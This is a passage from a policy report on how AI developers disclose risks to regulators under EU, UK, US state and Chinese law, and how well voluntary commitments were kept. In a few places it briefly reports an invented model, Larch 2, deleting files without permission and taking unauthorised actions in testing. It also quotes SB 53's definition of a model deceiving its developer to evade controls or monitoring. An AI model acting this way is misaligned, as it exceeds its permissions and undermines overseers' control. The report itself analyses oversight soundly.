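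- It notified all users and gave them longer notice.
- It made the objection form easier to use, put it inside the apps and kept it open for more than a year.
- It strengthened its technical protections, such as removing identifying details, filtering the training data and filtering the model's output.

The commission also required a follow-up report, which it expected in October 2025, on how well the safeguards were working. The exchange had begun voluntarily and now included monitoring results.

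Meta had planned to train on public posts unless a user objected, and it went on to do so. Its disclosure led to better notices, an objection form that worked and more filtering, but Meta never had to ask for consent. The Austrian privacy group noyb threatened a class action over the lack of consent. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary otherwise critical of the authorities, seems to overstate the change when it describes the final conditions as bearing "little resemblance" to the original proposal.

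The Irish commission didn't declare the training lawful either, and said it would continue to assess compliance. Malta's authority, the IDPC, questioned in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* (2025) whether Meta needed such a broad range of posts. It also warned that data cannot be withdrawn from a model once the model has been trained on it, which may conflict with people's right to have their data erased.

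### X and Grok

If data cannot be removed from a model, a company has to inform the authority before training rather than shortly before launch. The clearest example is X (formerly Twitter), which began using Europeans' public posts to train its AI chatbot, Grok, on 7 May 2024. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had been in what it called "extensive engagement" with X about the training, but without a satisfactory result.

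On 8 August the commission applied to the Irish High Court under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, which lets it seek an order suspending or banning a use of data when people's rights need urgent protection. No lead authority in Europe had done this before, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). X agreed the same day to stop using the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August.

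Ms Justice Reynolds, who heard the application, was struck that X seemed to accept the need for extra safeguards but had not introduced them until months after it began using the data for training, and then not for all users at once. The Data Protection Commission (2024) published these remarks on 4 September, when X made its undertaking permanent and the case ended.

The undertaking is binding, but it covers only posts from about twelve weeks, and the court never ruled on whether training a chatbot on public posts is lawful. On the same day, the commission asked the European board for its opinion, so the dispute with X also helped produce the guidance under which Meta resumed.

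All three companies had some contact with the regulator before it intervened. Meta described its plans before training and was delayed by nearly a year, but it ended up with a version the regulator was prepared to monitor. Google gave a few days' notice of a finished product and was delayed by a month. X talked to the regulator while already using the data, and the regulator took it to court. A company that cared only about speed might prefer Google's approach, since the regulator never made Google retrain anything.

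### Audits by consent

The ICO tried a more thorough kind of voluntary disclosure between August 2023 and May 2024. It audited consenting makers of AI recruitment tools, such as software that searches for candidates, scores applications or assesses video interviews. Auditors read the companies' policies and design documents, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and checked the evidence. The audits did not cover generative AI or the analysis of biometric data, so the results provide little evidence about frontier models.

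The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) records 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and 3% in part, and rejected none.

The auditors found serious problems:

- Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics.
- Several companies guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and frequently had no lawful ground for doing so.
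- Some built databases from millions of people's online profiles, usually without those people knowing, and several intended to keep the information indefinitely.
- One company had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test and relied on its being "at least better than random".

Few companies would disclose such practices in a fact sheet. The auditors found them because they could examine the systems and the related paperwork, and the companies presumably let them in partly because they expected advice rather than a fine. The drawback is that the public learns about the practices but not who was responsible. The ICO calls the company in its main case studies "Organisation A", so a job applicant cannot tell whether a particular employer uses that company's software.

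The audits also show that a regulator would have learned rather little from the companies' DPIAs alone. Most companies had completed one before using personal data, but some wrote theirs afterwards or just before the auditors came. Many left out essentials, such as how data moved through the system or whether a less intrusive method would be enough. One maker of game-based tests had marked several questions "N/A" or left them unfinished, and had not reviewed its assessments since 2019 despite significant changes to the product.

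Several providers had also wrongly classed themselves as "processors", companies that handle data only on a client's instructions. The duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment falls on the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. A provider that mislabels itself can therefore pass the whole obligation to recruiters who don't know how the tool works.

How fully the companies carried out the recommendations is less certain. In its news release, ICO (2024) said it had followed up with the organisations and confirmed that they had implemented the recommended actions. In the full report, it said only that it had followed up with "certain organisations" that had significant outstanding problems and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards implementing" its advice. The acceptance rate therefore measures what companies promised. Companies that agree to an audit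 are also probably more cooperative than those that don't.

### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop a product under a regulator's supervision before launch. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened one in 2019. Companies and public bodies apply to join, agree on a plan of work and receive free advice on how data-protection law applies to what they are building. Onfido, an early participant, checks identities by comparing people's faces with the photos on their documents. It used the sandbox to work on bias in its software.

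The ICO gives participants some protection in return for openness. If they accidentally break data-protection law while developing the product, it does not immediately take enforcement action. Without this protection, a company that voluntarily discloses a problem may be giving the regulator the evidence for a fine. Participants must still obey the law, and the ICO doesn't certify their products.

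The EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes in the member states and shields participants from fines if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Both kinds of sandbox suit a small company with a specific product better than a large developer with a general-purpose model. Unlike a hospital's triage tool, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has no definite purpose or known group of users, and its developer may be unwilling to wait while a regulator works through its possible uses.

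### What happened when regulators came in after launch

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, when it had no office in the EU. In March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, responded with an emergency ban. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let users keep their data out of training and added age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's commentary.

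The penalty came much later, in November 2024, when the Garante decided to fine OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without a legal basis, had not given people enough information and had failed to check users' ages. It also faulted OpenAI for not notifying it of the March breach, a disclosure that was mandatory.

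On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. According to a law firm's summary, ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the case should have moved to Ireland then, even though the Garante had already opened it and the alleged violations were older. Other national authorities had sent their files to Ireland. The court published its full reasoning on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026).

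The allegations still stand, and the Irish commission will presumably deal with them. But the ruling allows a developer to change its regulator during an investigation by opening an office. ADVANT Nctm makes this point to AI companies, calling the choice of country a "strategic lever for risk management". The ruling also makes the Irish commission's habit of negotiating changes with companies matter more, since the commission will handle more of the important cases.

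In February 2023, the Garante also ordered the developer of Replika, a "virtual friend" chatbot that had been available since 2017, to suspend the service in Italy because of risks to children. Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025) reports that the investigation found no legal basis for using people's data and no system for verifying their age. The Garante fined the company €5 million, and no court is known to have overturned the fine. Italy also banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and that ban was still in force in March 2026.

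Late intervention can work, as in Italy, where the ChatGPT ban changed the product faster than the Irish talks changed Meta's plans. The Italian fine contributed little, since OpenAI had made its changes about a year and a half before the Garante decided on it. In both countries, companies gave way when the regulator threatened their access to the market or to the data.

According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's commentary, OpenAI and others would never have made such changes voluntarily. This is plausible for legal notices and opt-outs, which reduce a developer's training data and bring it little benefit. It is less convincing in general, because OpenAI and Anthropic repaired safeguards after the British AI Security Institute, which has no power over them, found weaknesses. Those repairs also protected the companies from embarrassment and misuse, so their interests were much closer to the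 testers'.

According to the commentary, negotiated outcomes improve particular products but set no precedent from which other developers can learn what the law requires. By March 2026, no European authority apart from the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, although several had opened investigations in 2023.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. A Commission staff document circulated through the Council of the EU covers the "notion of high risk" and the lists of activities that do or do not need a DPIA. National authorities currently draw up their own lists, which the Commission would replace with common ones for the whole EU.

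This could make DPIAs more consistent, and a company would no longer have to compare 27 countries' lists. But if a type of AI training were on the exempt list, a developer could start it without writing a DPIA, and nothing would trigger a consultation under Article 36. The Commission also proposed that companies report data breaches to authorities only when the risk to people is high, and within 96 hours instead of 72.

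The provisions on AI training could affect voluntary disclosure more. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it includes safeguards for the use of sensitive data in AI training and "clarifications" of the lawful ground for using personal data. The member states rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, which would have put some information outside the law.

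Critics think the result still favours developers. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb accused the member states of approving the "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies. The EU's data-protection authorities had given the original proposal conditional support in February, with serious reservations, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* (2026). In late October the European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the final text could be quite different.

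Meta negotiated with the Irish commission for more than a year, partly because nobody was sure whether its AI training was legal. A statute that settled the question would save honest companies time and money, but it would also remove one of their main reasons for showing a regulator their plans in advance.

### Dangers that involve no personal data

Even a perfect data protection impact assessment (DPIA) would leave out most of what the testing institutes look for. Nearly every large model was trained on some personal data, which gives the data-protection authority a reason to open a case, but its questions must then be about the data.

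Data-protection authorities can act on some kinds of bad output, such as false statements about a real person, which fall under the GDPR's accuracy rule. A Polish security researcher complained to his country's regulator after ChatGPT invented details of his life. The accuracy rule does not cover Larch 2's skill at correcting laboratory protocols, even if a virologist might find that skill alarming.

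Whether a developer must report a model's behaviour to a data-protection authority can depend on what data the same behaviour affects. Larch 2 deleted files without permission in 14 sessions during its internal trial. If the files held customers' records, the deletions may have been a data breach, which current law would require the company to report within 72 hours unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If they held only source code, the company would not have to report the deletions to the data-protection authority.

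## Which disclosures does the law now require?

The European Union and California already require developers of the most capable AI models to disclose how they assess dangerous capabilities and what they found. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027, though some of the Illinois duties start a year later. China has required companies to file public chatbots with the state since 2023. The European and American laws apply whether or not a danger involves personal data, so they could cover Larch 2's ability to correct laboratory protocols.

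The first American duty of this kind was federal and lasted less than fifteen months. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on directing industry for national defence. The order required companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of adversarial tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, and federal officials have since relied on voluntary arrangements to obtain adversarial test results. California, New York and Illinois later adopted the 10^26 threshold, but none of them revived the duty to report training runs to the government.

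### What the EU requires of general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed disclosure duties on companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text of that part of the act, requires these developers to publish a summary of the content used for training. They must also give companies that want to build products on the model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations, and give the AI Office and national authorities the full technical documentation on request. Developers who release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the last two duties, unless the model poses what the act calls systemic risk.

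Annex XI of the act sets the minimum contents of the technical file. According to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, these include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policies, release date, architecture and number of parameters. The developer must also describe the training data and how much computing power and energy the model took. Such a file identifies a model well but contains little about its dangerous capabilities.

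Under the *EU AI Act*, developers of models with systemic risk must also describe in the technical file how they evaluated the model, what the results were and what adversarial testing they did. This category covers models about as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs to it if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models, for example because of their number of users or their access to tools.

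A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model reaches the threshold, or after learning that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects companies to estimate their computing needs before the main training run starts, so the EU may hear of a model months before it is finished. The notice contains little information about what the model will be able to do.

Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* requires these developers to test the model with state-of-the-art methods, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The act defines a serious incident broadly enough to include a single death that an AI system caused only indirectly.

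The Commission could not fine developers for ignoring these duties in the first year. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the duties took effect in August 2025, but Article 101, which sets the fines, did not apply until 2 August 2026. The Commission's powers to demand documents and access to a model started on the same day. A developer now risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the ceiling for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

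### What the code of practice adds

The act does not specify what a good risk assessment looks like or when the AI Office should see it. The July 2025 code of practice fills in those details for companies that sign it. Its safety and security chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk, calls for two main documents.

One is what the code calls a Safety and Security Framework. In it the company states which levels of risk it considers acceptable, and it has to consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. The company sends the framework to the AI Office, normally without redactions, within five business days of confirming it.

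The other document, the Model Report, covers a particular model and describes its test results, its safeguards, and any reports by outside evaluators. The company must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. For Larch 2, the company might argue that the model's virology skills are tolerable because its filters block most dangerous requests. It would then have to acknowledge that this argument no longer holds if someone steals the weights and runs the model without filters.

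The AI Office should have the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version first. The AI Office may therefore have no time to read the report before the launch, and it has no power to delay the launch to do so. Even so, the company has to deliver the report without being asked, whereas under the act alone it has to provide its technical file only when the AI Office requests it.

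The code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Companies that sign the code can show compliance more easily. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that other companies can expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when setting fines.

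The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, states that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, even for companies that sign them. With such a presumption, the Commission would have to prove that a company following the code had still broken the law. Companies will get one only by following formal European standards, once those exist. Most large developers signed the code in the summer of 2025, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

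### High-risk systems and the postponement

The AI Act has separate disclosure rules for high-risk systems, which it defines by their use. Even a simple program can be high-risk if it ranks job applicants, and a frontier model may not be high-risk until someone applies it to such a task. Providers of systems for sensitive areas such as recruitment, education and policing must register them in an EU database. If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, its provider must tell the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner if someone has died or critical infrastructure has failed.

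These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the July regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the core rules for high-risk systems. This regulation is separate from the data-protection omnibus, which is still under negotiation. The core rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were unprepared.

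The European Union postponed the sections of the act that define high-risk systems and set out their providers' duties, but not the provisions on registration and incident reports. Those provisions have formally applied since August 2026. Until the definition also applies, however, there are presumably no high-risk systems to register or report on.

A provider can also decide that its system is harmless even though it is used in a sensitive area, for instance because it only sorts documents for a human decision-maker. The provider must still register, but with less information than before, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. This requires more disclosure than the rule for data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), which a company can often keep private.

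The same amendments made the AI Office the supervisor of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. In these cases it can ask for information by "simple request" or by formal decision. Answering a simple request is voluntary, but a false or misleading answer can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The American voluntary arrangements have no published equivalent of this rule, although general federal law on false statements to officials might apply.

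### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 came out of dissatisfaction with voluntary reporting. In its opening findings, lawmakers credit the major developers with voluntarily publishing safety frameworks but object that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter one (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

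AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's full text, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

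A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A smaller frontier developer must publish only basic details, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

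California's reports are published on a public website. The state gets little information in advance and cannot ask a company to wait. Letting CAISI test a model does not count as deploying it, so no report is due. Giving the model to a bank to strengthen its defences might count, because the bank would be using the model rather than evaluating it. A company that shares a model early with trusted partners under the White House framework may therefore have to publish its Californian report weeks before the general launch. But the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and outsiders cannot tell whether the framework involves one because it is unpublished.

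The most unusual provision covers models that a company uses internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. For the first time, an American authority has a legal right to regular information about models that the public may never see. The word "any" weakens this requirement somewhat. The company's framework must describe how it assesses internal risks, but the company decides how often and how thoroughly to assess them, and the quality of the summary depends on that assessment.

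Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition is narrow:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
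- loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

If a hospital relied on Larch 2's miscalculated dose and a child died, that would probably be a serious incident in the EU. In California, it would not be a critical safety incident, because the model did not escape anyone's control and the harm was far below the catastrophic level. California also would not require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was hurt. The 19 unauthorised actions during British testing in July 2026 probably fell outside California's definition too. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which covers a theft of weights that leads only to property damage.

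Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for those that don't.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally rather different from California's law, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought it close. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, calls the amended act the final version. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's thresholds, its definition of a critical safety incident and most of its list of what a framework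 must cover.

New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California does. The period starts when the company learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, whereas California's starts when the company discovers the incident. If engineers see such facts at noon on 1 March and take a week to confirm them, the report is due by noon on 4 March in New York and by 23 March in California. A company that operates in both states will in practice work to the New York deadline. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

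From January, a large developer will also need a current disclosure statement on file before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model. The specific fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, on top of the company's unpaid share of the running costs. More significantly, the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that receives the reports can write rules, and it may consider requiring further reports or publications. New York could therefore require more than California without passing another law.

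Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies mandatory audits as the law's biggest departure from the other two. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds and maximum penalties, and New York's 72-hour deadline. A similar registration duty starts on 1 January 2027. The duties to have a framework and to undergo annual audits by an independent third party start on 1 January 2028. Companies that qualify as large developers after that date have 90 days before the audit duty applies.

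The audit rules are much more specific than those of the White House accord. In Illinois, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must be competent in frontier-model safety and gets access to all materials reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer may still be able to choose a sympathetic auditor, since the rules do not plainly exclude a firm that earlier advised it on its controls.

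An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer substantially met the requirements of the act, including the requirement to follow its own framework. This is different from checking safety, because a company with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and get a clean report. The state may also learn less than the auditor, because the act entitles state officials to the audit report "with redactions", and the developer makes those redactions.

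Employees are another source of information. California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both forbid developers to punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but New York's act has no such protection. The California and Illinois laws also require an anonymous internal reporting channel, monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these three requirements as going beyond California's law.

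### China's filing requirement

China's rules come closer to requiring permission. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this covers most public chatbots. Companies complete the larger filing for generative models before launch, submitting information on training data, safety measures and test results, and officials may try the model themselves. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The forbidden content includes threats to state power and national unity as well as discrimination and violations of privacy, so officials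 learn from the filing how well a company censors its product, but much less about whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in China. Regulators can order corrections or suspend a service.

Incident reporting is still unusual worldwide. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

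### Developers still set their own thresholds

The three American state laws require a company to publish the threshold at which it considers a model dangerous, but they let the company choose that threshold. California's law requires disclosure of the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer", and the other two repeat the phrase. Larch 2's maker might promise extra safeguards for any model that beats trained biologists at finding mistakes in protocols, as Larch 2 did by 41 to 33. A rival whose model also scored 41 might promise them only for models that score above 55. The rival could then release its model without the safeguards and still comply with all three laws.

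The state laws make it an offence to break a published promise, which no purely voluntary scheme can do. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the promises modest. A company can also change its promises without official approval. If it materially weakens its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification does not have to be convincing, but it must not be materially false or misleading.

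*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, presents this freedom as deliberate. AI changes so fast that lawmakers who set rules early may lock in bad ones, so California trusts the companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence. Later laws can build on what the state learns. This is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, but it depends on the state being able to verify what companies publish, and SB 53 itself requires neither an audit nor an inspection.

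EU law leaves developers less freedom. Signatories to the code choose their own risk levels, but they have to cover the four named dangers and justify their choices to the AI Office. The Commission can reject those choices, because the act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks as well as describe them. It can ask for stronger safeguards even if a company has followed its own framework. China's regulator sets the pass marks itself, though mostly for content rather than dangerous capabilities.

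The table compares these laws with CAISI's voluntary testing agreements. The EU row covers models with systemic risk, and the state rows cover large developers.

| Law or scheme | Timing | Content | Verification | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks of reaching or foreseeing the threshold; technical file on request; prompt incident reports | Training details, test results and incidents; code signatories add a framework and a Model Report | AI Office can demand documents and test the model | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No advance approval; can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
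| California SB 53 | Public report by release; internal-use summaries normally every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Framework, summaries of risk assessments, incidents | No required audit | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | As in California, plus a statement of ownership | No required audit | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None on safety grounds |
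| Illinois SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | As in New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | Independent auditor | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None on safety grounds |
| China's Interim Measures | Filing before public launch, in practice | Security assessment, algorithm, training data | Regulator reviews the filing and may test the model | Orders to correct or suspend the service, and penalties under other laws | Yes, for public services |
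| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | Before and after release | Access to the model itself | CAISI's own tests | None | None |

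## Do companies disclose what they promised, and does a legal duty change that?

Companies have kept their disclosure promises unevenly. They readily report what their models can do but are less open about how they tested them, and few have left any public sign that they told a government something in confidence. The new legal duties have led to more documents and the first accusations of breach, but it is too early to say whether they have led to better information.

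*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the 2023 pledges. It covers the 15 companies that signed in 2023, plus Apple. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each company against evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, with 13%.

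Companies had the lowest average score on the commitment to protect model weights from theft. The paper's abstract puts that average at 17%, but its results section puts it at 22.9%, because the paper scores Palantir at zero on this commitment in one place and at 100% in another. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

On disclosure, the results varied enormously from one indicator to the next:

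| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report the model's capabilities | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score on capabilities to market forces, which is surely right, since a company that describes what its model can do is also advertising it. Limitations are less attractive to publish. Apple, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI all scored zero on reporting them, even though OpenAI had the best total score. To earn the point, a company had to describe limitations of the particular model, such as the invented model Larch 2 miscalculating one in 30 children's doses, rather than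 give a general warning that chatbots make mistakes.

Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for safety evaluations. Similarly, vendors describe uses well and testing poorly in the fact sheets they fill in for public agencies.

The scorers credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with informing government, because of their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Selling AI to an agency, testifying to Congress or answering an investigator did not count. Meta argued that it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the scorers gave credit only for information that went beyond public disclosure.

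### When missing evidence counts as failure

The study's main weakness is that a company scores zero when it has published no evidence, even though only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish. If Larch 2's maker gave CAISI its whole file in confidence and announced nothing, it would score zero for sharing information with government. A rival that announced a testing agreement would get the point even if it had not yet handed over a model.

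The scorers also ignored press reports, so Google could not earn a point from Politico's April 2024 report that Google DeepMind had given the British institute some early access to a model. Companies may have sensible security reasons for staying silent about model weights.

Some scores are too generous. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the American institute, whether or not they told it anything. Most companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated images and sound, including several with no models that produce either.

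Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores before discussing the rest. Two people guessing at random on these yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time, so differences of a few points between companies mean little. But the gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large for scoring disputes to explain.

In an earlier inquiry, a year after the first pledges, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies contained evidence of adversarial testing and watermarking but less evidence of progress on information sharing or public reporting. This partly answers the objection about missing evidence, because a company with a good confidential record could have mentioned it to Heikkilä without revealing its contents.

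The zeros are most damaging for public reporting, where the companies had promised to publish. The average there was 64%.

### What safety frameworks promise to governments

The White House text left companies to decide what to tell governments. A company's own safety framework is the natural place to be more specific, but most frameworks are no more specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

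The scorers used a demanding standard, adapted from practices in aviation, nuclear power and other industries with decades of experience. One of them, Siméon Campos, had led the work that proposed it. A score of 18% means that a company never made many of the promises the scorers would expect from a mature industry, not that it broke 82% of its promises. The scores also don't measure whether companies did what they wrote.

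On promises to share the results of model evaluations, the companies ranged from zero to 77%:

- Anthropic (77%) promised summaries to the public and information to government bodies. It also undertook to notify an authority if a model needed stronger protection than the second level of its safety scale.
- OpenAI (64%) promised to publish the considerations behind major releases, but did not promise to alert anyone if a model reached "Critical", its highest level of danger.
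- Microsoft (64%) promised to publish capabilities and limitations, and appeared to share details of its safeguards with an industry association.
- Google DeepMind (43%) said it was "aiming" to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reached one of its danger thresholds and posed a material risk to public safety. It did not promise to publish its results.

Under Google DeepMind's wording, a government would hear about a dangerous model only if the company judged the risk to be material and then acted on its aim to inform the government. Companies can disclose more than they have promised, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it published its finding that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical" for cyberattacks.

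None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 showed why such a promise might matter. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the company fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them had been its contact with the evaluators Redwood Research and METR during reviews of the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". That may be true, but outsiders cannot judge it without a published rule on what evaluators can see and say.

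Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions. Few published a log of changes with reasons, so readers cannot easily tell whether a company was making a sensible correction or backing away from a promise.

### A transparency index that rose and fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they make public about their models, from training data to effects on users. The average was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues). IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people used their models after release.

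Part of the fall is an artefact of the researchers changing the indicators for 2025 and adding companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. The 2024 rise also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers had asked developers to submit reports, and in response developers released previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators each. Companies evidently had no strong commercial reason to keep some of this information secret, since they released it when the researchers asked specific questions and were going to publish the scores.

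The large frontier developers ranked in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. If so, public pressure can raise the lowest scores but do little to improve the rest.

### Late reports, missing reports and disputed access

Averages can hide individual failures, several of which happened in 2025.

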